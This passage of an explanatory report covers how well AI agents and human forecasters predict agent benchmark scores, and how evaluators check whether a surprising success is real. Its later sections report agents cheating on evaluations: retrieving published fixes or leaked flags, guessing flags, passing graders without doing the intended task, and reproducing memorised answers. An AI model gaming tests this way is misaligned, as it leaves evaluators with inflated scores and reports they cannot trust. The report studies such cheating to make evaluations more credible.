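| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | −0.305 | 2,595 | 28,276 |

Gemini's forecasts were too optimistic, and those of the three GPT models were too pessimistic. Only the two Claude models beat the constant forecast. All six models underestimated how many tokens they would use, Gemini by a factor of 31.

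A comparison with the SWE-bench Pro results suggests why the forecasts err in both directions. From the easier benchmark to the harder one, Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast rose from 93% to 99%, while its success rate fell from 81% to 22%. Claude Opus 4.5's forecast fell from 77% to 64%, while its success rate fell from 81% to 27%. The comparison is rough because the prompts and scaffolds differed, but the forecasts changed far less than the success rates. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by its details while ignoring how often such cases turn out well.

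Some of the pessimism may come from an unclear question. Fradkin and Krishnan's prompt contained the problem and the test commands, but the results came from a strong outside scaffold that let the agent run tests and revise its work. On 50 of the tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 74% in that scaffold but only 48% in a simpler one the researchers built, even with a second try. Its average forecast of 63% was too low for the strong scaffold but would have been too high for the simpler one.

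Fradkin and Krishnan also simulated auctions to see what these errors would cost. A model that wins a job receives a payment if it succeeds and pays a $2 penalty if it fails. With a forecast chance of success p, it breaks even at a price of

b = (token cost + 2(1 − p)) / p.

Ignoring token cost, this is $0.15 at Gemini's average forecast and $1.16 at GPT-5.2's. The simulated buyer would pay at most a random amount between $0 and $1, so a bid of $1.16 could never win. GPT-5.2 won 5% of its auctions and earned less than one cent per task. It would have earned 39 cents per task if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini won 85% and earned 30 cents per task. Its overconfidence was profitable because it could solve most of the tasks. At a 22% success rate, the same bids would have lost a lot of money, because Gemini would have paid the penalty on nearly four in five jobs.

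### Correcting estimates with past results

One possible remedy for neglect of base rates is to supply them. Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its record on the other tasks, including its pass rate, its average forecast and, given enough data, its results on the same software project. The average forecast rose from 73% to 81%, close to the actual 79%, and the average Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.169. A constant forecast of 79% would have scored slightly better, at about 0.166. The models still had little ability to tell which tasks they would pass, and auction profits hardly changed.

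Agents differ in how they respond to experience. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model could solve half. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the models saw the outcome of every contract they accepted. After eight contracts, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 became choosier, accepted about half the offers and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 scarcely changed and roughly broke even. The profit came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, because the models' ability to pick the right ones improved only slightly.

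A more systematic method is XConf, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. It keeps a store of the model's past tasks, each with the confidence it stated, the graded outcome and a short lesson. In one illustrative record, an agent orders groceries and is 90% confident because every command returned a success code, but the delivery date is wrong. For a new task, the method works as follows:

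1. The model completes the task and states its confidence.
2. The system finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model had stated a similar confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded.
3. The model reads these records, names any mistake that keeps recurring, and states its confidence again.
4. The final estimate is the average of the past success rate and the new confidence.

When a model gives 90% confidence on tasks where it usually succeeds six times in ten, XConf produces a much lower estimate. The usual alternative is to have the model answer ten times and measure how much the answers agree. XConf matched or beat that method's AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons while generating only one answer. On agent tasks, discarding the least confident 10% of attempts raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points.

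XConf needs a store of graded attempts, and attempts from another model fail as a substitute where the two models make different mistakes. XConf also produces its estimate after the agent has finished the task. An evaluator could use the same lookup of similar tasks before a run, but would have to test how much accuracy this loses.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, changes the model itself. At every step, the agent states its confidence c that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, training rewards each of these statements with

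1 − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so the agent does best on average by stating the true probability.

Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text-based household tasks, text adventure games and a simulated online shop. Training on recorded attempts raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 on the household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 in the games and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the shop. When the model trained on live household tasks instead, the average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it solved as many tasks as before.

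The step number and the length of the agent's output explain part of the gain in AUROC. A formula that used only these two scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in the same three environments. After a statistical correction for both, the trained confidence still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but found it much harder to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This matters little for a pre-run forecast, which only has to tell tasks apart. A bigger uncertainty is whether the method works for stronger agents on long programming or security tasks.

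### Predicting a benchmark from its description

Language models can also forecast the overall score on a benchmark that nobody has run. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built PRECOG, a collection of 2,290 results from published papers, for *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. Each result is paired with a description of the task, data, model instructions and scoring method that omits the benchmark's name and any results. The forecaster reads the description and predicts the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

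GPT-5's forecasts of the 1,523 results from 2025 missed by 14.6 points on average, compared with 23.0 for predicting the average score every time. Its stated confidence was of some use on results measured by accuracy, where the average error fell to 9.9 points when Park and colleagues kept only its most confident forecasts.

A forecaster might predict published results well because it has already seen them. To rule this out, Park and colleagues collected 79 results from new papers in September 2025 and had GPT-5 predict them before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5 could search the web, and its average error was 14.0 points after they excluded any forecast for which it had found the paper itself.

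Human experts were less accurate than GPT-5. Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in the field, each predicted 20 scores from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 and 21.7 for always predicting the average score. The experts had only the text and no training in forecasting, so a practised team might do better.

An average error of 14.6 points is small enough for some decisions, but far too large for choosing between two agents whose scores differ by 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 80% of results will fall within 23 points of the forecast. A model forecast to score 50% on a new benchmark then has only about a 1% chance of scoring above 90%, so the designers can reasonably go ahead without worrying that the benchmark will be too easy. If the forecast is 85%, that chance is about 39%, and they should try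 some sample tasks before paying for the rest.

These figures may overstate how accurately agent performance can be forecast. The 2025 results in PRECOG are for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, mostly on tests of knowledge and reasoning. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold and budget. GPT-5.2's score dropped from 74% to 48% between two scaffolds, a larger difference than PRECOG's average error.

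## Forecasts of future benchmark scores and how they turned out

Next year's best score on a benchmark will usually come from an agent that nobody has built yet, so a forecaster has to extrapolate from older agents or guess how fast developers will improve them. Several people and groups have written such forecasts since the end of 2024, and many can now be checked. Forecasts of percentage scores were off by between less than one and about 20 percentage points, and the forecasts with the largest errors were all too low.

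People made forecasts like these before agents were common. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and within a year models had scored much higher than the forecasters expected.

### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of extrapolating benchmark scores, then used one of them in February 2025 to forecast what agents would achieve by January 2026. The method has two steps:

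1. Fit a straight line to the general ability of the best models against their release dates. The measure of ability is an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The line uses only models that no earlier model had beaten.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts the rating into a benchmark score. This step uses every model with both numbers, including weaker ones.

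If x is the release date, z the rating and y the benchmark score as a fraction, the two steps are

z = a + bx and ln(y / (1 − y)) = c + dz.

Putting the first formula into the second gives

ln(y / (1 − y)) = (c + da) + dbx.

The log-odds of the forecast score therefore rise in a straight line over time, as they do in the simplest method in the comparison, which fits an S-curve directly to release dates. But the two-step method can use data from more models. Only a few of the best models have results on any one agent benchmark, while almost all of the publicly available ones have an Elo rating.

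To choose between the methods, Pimpale and colleagues backtested them by forecasting past results using only earlier data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for the best models, in percentage points. PC-1 is a single number that summarises what a model's scores on several benchmarks have in common.

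| Measure of ability used in between | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They chose the method based on release date and Elo, which came second, because many leading models lack the benchmark results that PC-1 requires. An error of 9.5 points is respectable, but the backtest covered knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, not agent tasks. Some of its test periods were also as short as two months, while the agent forecasts extended almost a year ahead.

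The forecasts came in two versions, one for low elicitation and one for high. Elicitation is the effort people spend on scaffolds, prompts and computing budget to bring out what a model can do. For the low-elicitation version, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in one simple scaffold, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation version added the best scores from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

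The table compares both versions with Epoch AI's record of the best scores at the end of 2025. RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks, has its own scale, where 0 is the quality of the starting code and 1 is the level human experts reached.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best agents | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
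| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

For the best agents, the method's forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The simple-scaffold forecasts are harder to judge, because checking them requires running the newer models in the same scaffold. The RE-Bench forecast has the same problem, since it relied on results from METR, which had put little effort into elicitation.

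Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and on Cybench around December 2026. Judging by the pace between January and those dates, progress was about three months behind the forecast on SWE-bench Verified and about six months ahead on Cybench. On RE-Bench, agents passed the expert level about a year before the central forecast of December 2026. That early result fell within the forecast's 95% interval, but the interval was very wide, running from August 2025 to May 2033.

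Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted the forecasts mostly to models that improved through more initial training. With o1, OpenAI had just introduced models that improve by reasoning longer before answering. The results were consistent with this warning on two of the three benchmarks.

### What 421 people expected

The survey by Binksmith and colleagues covered the same three benchmarks and two others, OSWorld and FrontierMath. OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath has extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the median forecasts with the results.

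| Benchmark | Best score at first | Best score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | no new score | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no new score | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024, partway through the survey. According to Time's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had been 4.4% a year earlier. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, and some respondents who expected slower progress on SWE-bench Verified seem to have based their forecasts on the old reference score of 55%.

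On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no progress after o3 would have missed by 30. The median forecast did well for a year in which the best score on OSWorld tripled.

The survey and the two-step method made almost the same errors on SWE-bench Verified (88% and 87%) and Cybench (62% and 66%). The survey relied on the judgement of hundreds of people and the two-step method on two fitted lines, so these errors probably came from the benchmarks themselves or from limits on what anyone could know about them at the time. On RE-Bench, the survey was far more accurate.

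The respondents were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Most came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran the survey. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This group forecast higher scores than the rest on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

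### One forecaster in two rounds

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, came third in the 2025 survey even though her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. She also predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any agent would reach on METR's tasks by the end of 2026, but soon decided that this forecast was too low.

When Cotra made the forecast on 14 January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled slightly less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have sped up recently, she set her median higher, at 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

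Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

The higher starting point justifies part of this change. If the horizon grew from 12 hours at the old pace for ten months, it would reach about 35 hours, well above her January median. To reach 100 hours in that time, it would have to double every 3.3 months. But METR's wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 had a lower bound of 5 hours, and growth from there at the old pace would reach only about 15 hours.

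In addition to citing the 12-hour estimate, Cotra pointed out that Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's longest software tasks at least once. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months. However, these projects had unusually precise specifications, and Cotra thought that agents' horizon on such work was already above 100 hours. They are therefore weaker evidence about METR's tasks, which are less precisely specified.

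By November, Cotra's January median did look too low. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That would be near the top of Cotra's January range and far below her March guess. However, Todd extrapolated the figure from Anthropic's internal index of model ability instead of timing agents on tasks of that length.

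METR's update that month fits either of Cotra's forecasts. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, and Kinniment and colleagues wrote in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In March, Cotra had already doubted that her colleagues could create enough new software tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year, which would make it unclear whether her forecast was right.

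### Expert panels and a published scenario

Expert panels surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute have also underestimated some benchmark scores. One panel forecast a best score of 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, but models reached 33%.

The panel also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. In May, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, though Naam reads METR's chart as showing about 4 hours for the same model. Agents had therefore either almost reached the forecast or already passed it, with seven months left in the year. Naam's comparisons between benchmark trends and companies' internal data imply an 80% horizon of six to nine hours by the autumn. That range is also an extrapolation, but the panel's forecast was probably too low.

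*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the leaders of the AI Futures Project, made the opposite error. In its version with very fast progress in coding, by late 2026 agents could complete tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they could complete tasks that take more than a year. One working month is about 160 hours, at least four times Todd's estimate. A fast scenario is not a median forecast, and the creators of *AI 2027* have since revised their forecasts, but the chart was influential and its numbers were too high.

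Progress inside AI companies may have been faster than *AI 2027* assumed. In November 2026, METR reported that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Whether the scenario was too fast or too slow therefore depends on which of its predictions one checks.

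### Why the forecasts missed

Poor elicitation is the best-supported explanation for forecasts that miss, because Pimpale and colleagues measured the effect of elicitation. On their fitted curves, models in a simple scaffold would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, nearly two years after the best agents. Forecasts extrapolated from poorly elicited results will therefore be too low if someone later elicits the models better.

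Limited elicitation effort may explain much of why the Cybench forecast was too low. Pimpale and colleagues noticed that their forecasts for simple scaffolds and for the best agents were only 11 points apart on Cybench, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified, and suggested that people had put far less effort into elicitation on Cybench. If elicitation helped agents on Cybench as much as on SWE-bench Verified, measured in log-odds, the simple-scaffold forecast of 55% would become 87% for the best agents. The result was 82%, much closer to 87% than to the 66% they forecast. The calculation doesn't prove that better scaffolds caused the rise, because new models also came out that year.

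Outdated starting scores also clearly affected the forecasts. On Cybench, respondents expected a gain of 27 points from the survey's starting score of 35%, but the true record was 45%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting score may instead have been too high, since some respondents reasoned from o3's 71.7%, a best-of-five score that the survey's rules excluded.

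A forecast can miss because the tasks or measurements changed after it was made. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%. The same increase would turn a 24-hour horizon into a 37-hour one, so a forecast that was exactly right on the old suite would look badly wrong on the new one. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from the old suite, partly because some were no longer available, so forecasters could not recompute the whole trend on the new tasks. Most of the new estimates still fell within the old confidence intervals.

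Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6%, which raised the survey's apparent error from 6 to 13 points. The RE-Bench score of 1.13, which is close to the median forecast, covers only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI adds that untested models might have scored higher.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and a likely reason is a ceiling on achievable scores. Respondents argued that reasoning models suit coding problems, that companies work hard to improve their scores on this benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI agrees with these arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that scores did not get closer to 90%. But it found that all the models it had run solved only 87% of the problems between them, so to match the median forecast of 88%, a single agent would have had to do slightly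 better than all of those models combined.

Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems held scores down to 80%, because it puts the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's audit suggests a higher rate, because the faulty problems it found make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and it did not examine every problem. An agent can still pass a faulty problem by luck or because it has seen the solution, so the error rate does not strictly limit scores. But a curve that levels off at 100%, like the one Pimpale and colleagues used, will probably be too high near the top of such a benchmark.

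A few survey respondents forecast an average score above 1.82 on the seven RE-Bench tasks, which is higher than the maximum possible. Time horizons have no maximum, but the tasks used to measure them are limited in length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Once agents solve nearly all of the tasks, a forecast of a longer horizon becomes hard to check.

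A new generation of models can also raise a score suddenly. The announcement of o3 raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% in one day. Only a few such releases happen each year, but a single one can make a previously reasonable forecast look far too low. The survey's final medians for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath may have been as accurate as they were partly because many people answered after this jump.

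It is often hard to tell a one-time jump from a faster trend. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. A similar question arises on a different measure in METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to thezvi, results from public models alone could be read as one large step at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after. Results from unreleased models point to a lasting acceleration, to about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

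According to thezvi, even METR's own team did not foresee a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate was about 2, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3, so the top of Greenblatt's range was near the bottom of METR's. Forecasters who relied on public results also lacked some of the data that showed the change.

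There is less evidence that forecasters chose the wrong curve, although the choice greatly affects the forecast. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons are growing tenfold each year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In one year, a five-hour horizon would grow to 50 hours at the faster rate and 15 hours at the slower one. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error uses a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

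Past data may not reveal such a slowdown in advance. Suppose that horizons follow an S-curve that levels off at 1,000 hours, an invented figure. The growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit agents have reached, so at 12 hours it is only 1.2% lower than it would be without a limit. Nobody could detect so small a change with confidence intervals as wide as METR's. At 500 hours the growth rate is half what it would be without a limit, but a difference that large appears too late to be useful.

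The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can also distort a trend, because horizons lengthen there with little improvement in ability. If ability improves at a steady rate, a trend fitted to agents passing through that stretch will tend to overestimate how fast horizons grow afterwards. Horizons have kept growing at the same pace or faster, so ability as measured by these tasks has probably improved faster than before.

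The common explanation that forecasters ignored past trends has the weakest support. Epoch AI guessed that this was one of two main causes of the Cybench miss after reading the reasons a few dozen survey respondents gave. Respondents mentioned how hard they thought the benchmark was instead of extrapolating. But Pimpale and colleagues did extrapolate, and their forecast was only 4 points higher than the survey's, so ignoring the trend can explain only a small part of a 20-point error.

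Epoch AI's other suggested cause is more specific to security benchmarks. Many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because these would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks and attract scrutiny, but companies reported them anyway. A forecaster can give one probability that agents reach a score and another that anyone publishes it.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

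Karnofsky (2025) argues in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI systems have matched humans on many recent benchmarks much faster than expected. People debating AI progress often make the stronger claim that forecasters always underestimate AI. Testing that claim requires expectations recorded in advance.

The survey is the fairest test here because its organisers chose the five benchmarks before anyone knew the results. Four of the median forecasts were too low, but two of those, for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were nearly exact. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least four out of five would be too low about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias. It is weaker still because a strong new model tends to raise scores on every benchmark at once, which means the five results are not independent.

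The other forecasts also lean toward being too low, though not conclusively. Those for LiveCodeBench Pro and the 80% horizon were too low or probably will be, as was Cotra's January median. Her forecasts for 2025 were too high, as were the horizons forecast in *AI 2027*. The two-step method missed in both directions, but the survey also covered its benchmarks, so it adds less evidence than it would if it had been tested on different ones.

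People tend to write about forecasts that miss badly. Cotra published a post about her January forecast within two months because it already looked wrong, but there is little reason to write about a forecast of 40% when the result is 40.7%. Examples collected from essays and news stories will therefore include too many large errors, and in a year of rapid progress these will mostly be forecasts that were too low.

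The survey's respondents were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress, so a more typical group might have forecast lower scores and missed by more. Even these respondents greatly underestimated AI company revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern about AI.

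Raising the survey's forecasts by a fixed amount would have barely improved their accuracy on the four benchmarks with percentage scores. The median forecasts for these were 6.6 points too low on average. Adding 6.6 points to each, a correction that could only be calculated after the results were in, would have reduced the average error only from 10.1 to 9.8 points. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld would have improved, but the error on SWE-bench Verified would have nearly doubled, and the almost perfect forecast for FrontierMath would have become much less accurate.

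## Checking whether an unexpected success is real

Changes to the tasks, the scaffold or the scoring sometimes made forecasts of overall scores miss, and they can also make a single result look surprising. Suppose that task I in the invented example, which had a forecast of 10%, is the *Cybench* task MOTP, and that the agent submitted the correct flag on its only attempt. The forecaster may have underestimated the agent, but a success due to luck, a weak grader, a leaked answer or a larger budget would also be recorded as a 1. An evaluator can tell most of these explanations apart with six checks, starting with fresh attempts at the task.

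### Fresh attempts

The evaluator runs the task again, say ten times, without changing anything. If the agent's success probability is 10%, it will succeed four or more times in ten only about 1.3% of the time, so that result nearly rules out luck. If the probability is 50%, the agent will succeed at most once only about 1.1% of the time. The evaluator should leave the original success out of this calculation because it is the reason they chose the task. An agent with a true 10% chance on each of 500 tasks will solve about 50 on the first attempt, but only about five of those 50 on a second attempt.

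Repeating a run doesn't show how the agent succeeded, because a leaked answer works every time. Several agents can also pass a task without doing what it is meant to test. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, tested models on CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known software vulnerability. On a few tasks, several models passed the grading without using the vulnerability.

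Very uneven results on the same task are also a warning sign. METR's 2024 guidelines give the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. The task may reward a lucky guess, have two plausible readings, or crash on some attempts.

### Reading the transcript

The transcript is the log of an attempt, with the agent's commands, their output and any reasoning the model shows. For MOTP, a reviewer would look for the point where the agent noticed the faulty comparison in the password check. If the agent got the flag without that step, it found another route, and the reviewer has to decide whether that route was legitimate.

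*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and what the task checks. A model can therefore cheat without breaking any stated rule. If the model used a legitimate shortcut that the forecaster overlooked, the task was easier than it seemed and the success is not cheating.

Hamin and Edelman report that CAISI used a language model to search its old logs for cheating, then had people confirm the results. Models had succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, 0.3% for SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% for CVE-Bench. These are lower bounds, because the search can miss cases. On Cybench, GPT-5 found published walkthroughs or flags online in three attempts, and o3 did so in one.

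A cheating rate of 0.3% matters when real successes are rare. If an agent has a 1% chance of legitimately solving each of a thousand hard tasks, it will solve about ten of them. Cheating on another 0.3% adds three successes, so almost a quarter of the unexpected successes would be false.

Attempts to cheat are much more common than successful cheating. Every model that CAISI checked had tried to guess a *Cybench* flag on at least one task, and no guess was right. A reviewer who sees a suspicious step therefore has to check whether that step produced the success. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting such behaviour separately in successful and failed attempts at a task. If nearly all of it occurs in failed attempts, it has not inflated the score much.

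When reviewers find cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
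|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour record for the end of 2026, which is about twice the first figure and a third of the second. METR considers none of the three measurements robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures is also flawed, because an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed.

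### A known wrong answer

Next, the evaluator submits an answer known to be wrong and checks that the grader rejects it. For MOTP, the evaluator can use the dummy flag in the copied files. In the Django username problem, the faulty pattern appears in two places, one for plain English letters and one for other alphabets, so the evaluator can submit a change that repairs only one of them. The hidden tests should fail it.

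The systematic version is mutation testing, in which software engineers plant many small faults in a correct program, one at a time, and count how many the tests catch. *GateTruth* (2026) uses it to audit chip-design benchmarks.

Weak tests are common enough to matter. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed these in depth, as did experienced engineers, five to a task. The agents' review found tests that could pass an incomplete solution in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found them in 9.4%. Counting every kind of fault, the agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. It withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-bench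 Pro.

Even good tests accept some work that maintainers would not merge. Kirgis and colleagues, citing METR's review, put this at about half of the work that passes SWE-bench's tests. METR cautions in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that the agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. If the pre-run record defined success as passing the tests, work that passes them still counts as a success when the forecast is scored, but the evaluator should be careful about claiming that the agent can do a maintainer's job.

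### Leaked and memorised answers

An agent can find an answer during the run or have memorized it in training. The transcript may reveal an answer found during the run, but some leaks are easy to overlook. CAISI discovered that agents had found a *Cybench* flag in a configuration file left within their reach, so cutting off the internet would not have prevented the leak.

A stronger check is to block the likely shortcuts and run the task again. Jain did this for SWE-bench Pro in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026). An auditing agent first read all 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without seeing which had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. Jain then removed the projects' later history and blocked most network access, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

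These numbers are also a reason to rerun a task after a suspicious success rather than just count it as a failure. The model solved about 55% of all tasks by retrieval and 32% without it. If it could still solve that 32% in the sealed environment, it must also have solved about three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had previously looked up. Counting every retrieval as a failure would have given a score of 32%, less than half of what the model scored when it had to solve the tasks itself.

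Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding agent and promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, so the study has a conflict of interest. Still, Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. A forecaster who extrapolated from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 could therefore have predicted the newer model's coding ability correctly and still been surprised by its score in the open environment.

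Memorised answers leave fewer traces. OpenAI first noticed them when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name, but the task description didn't make this clear. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the release notes of a later version of Django.

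The username problem has leaked in the same way. Given only the label django__django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task description and the repair, down to the line numbers. This does not prove that the model needed to remember the repair to solve the problem, because the repair changes only one symbol in each pattern and a capable model could work it out. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, an evaluator should have specific evidence before excluding a high-scoring task, such as a long verbatim quotation of a known solution, or a finished program written in one attempt when the task normally takes several rounds of debugging. The evaluator can also alter the task so that the remembered answer no longer works, and see whether the agent still succeeds.

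### The set-up named in the forecast

The evaluator then compares the run's set-up with the one in the pre-run record, including network access, which made a large difference in Jain's results. If anything differs, the evaluator should repeat the task in the set-up that the forecaster described. If the agent no longer succeeds, the original success is not evidence against the forecast.

A corrected benchmark often keeps its name, so the change is easy to miss. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post,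 reports that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed much the same. A forecast that was right for the first version would therefore look too low when compared with scores on the second.

### The budget, and what it takes to bring out an ability

The last check is the budget. The invented MOTP forecast allowed 2 million tokens. If the agent found the flag after 9 million, the event the forecaster called unlikely did not happen, and the outcome should still be recorded as 0. Many false predictions of failure probably arise when a forecaster mistakes failure in a simple, low-budget test for a lack of ability.

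Several recent measurements show how much the token budget can affect a result. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular gave agents far larger budgets than usual on private security tasks. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

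That regularity lets forecasters adjust for a different budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 4.6 doublings of the smaller, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points, and the forecast for 10 million tokens would be about 17%. The rule can only hold over a limited range, since success rates can't exceed 100%.

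AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) extended the work to other fields. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On security tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Models completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

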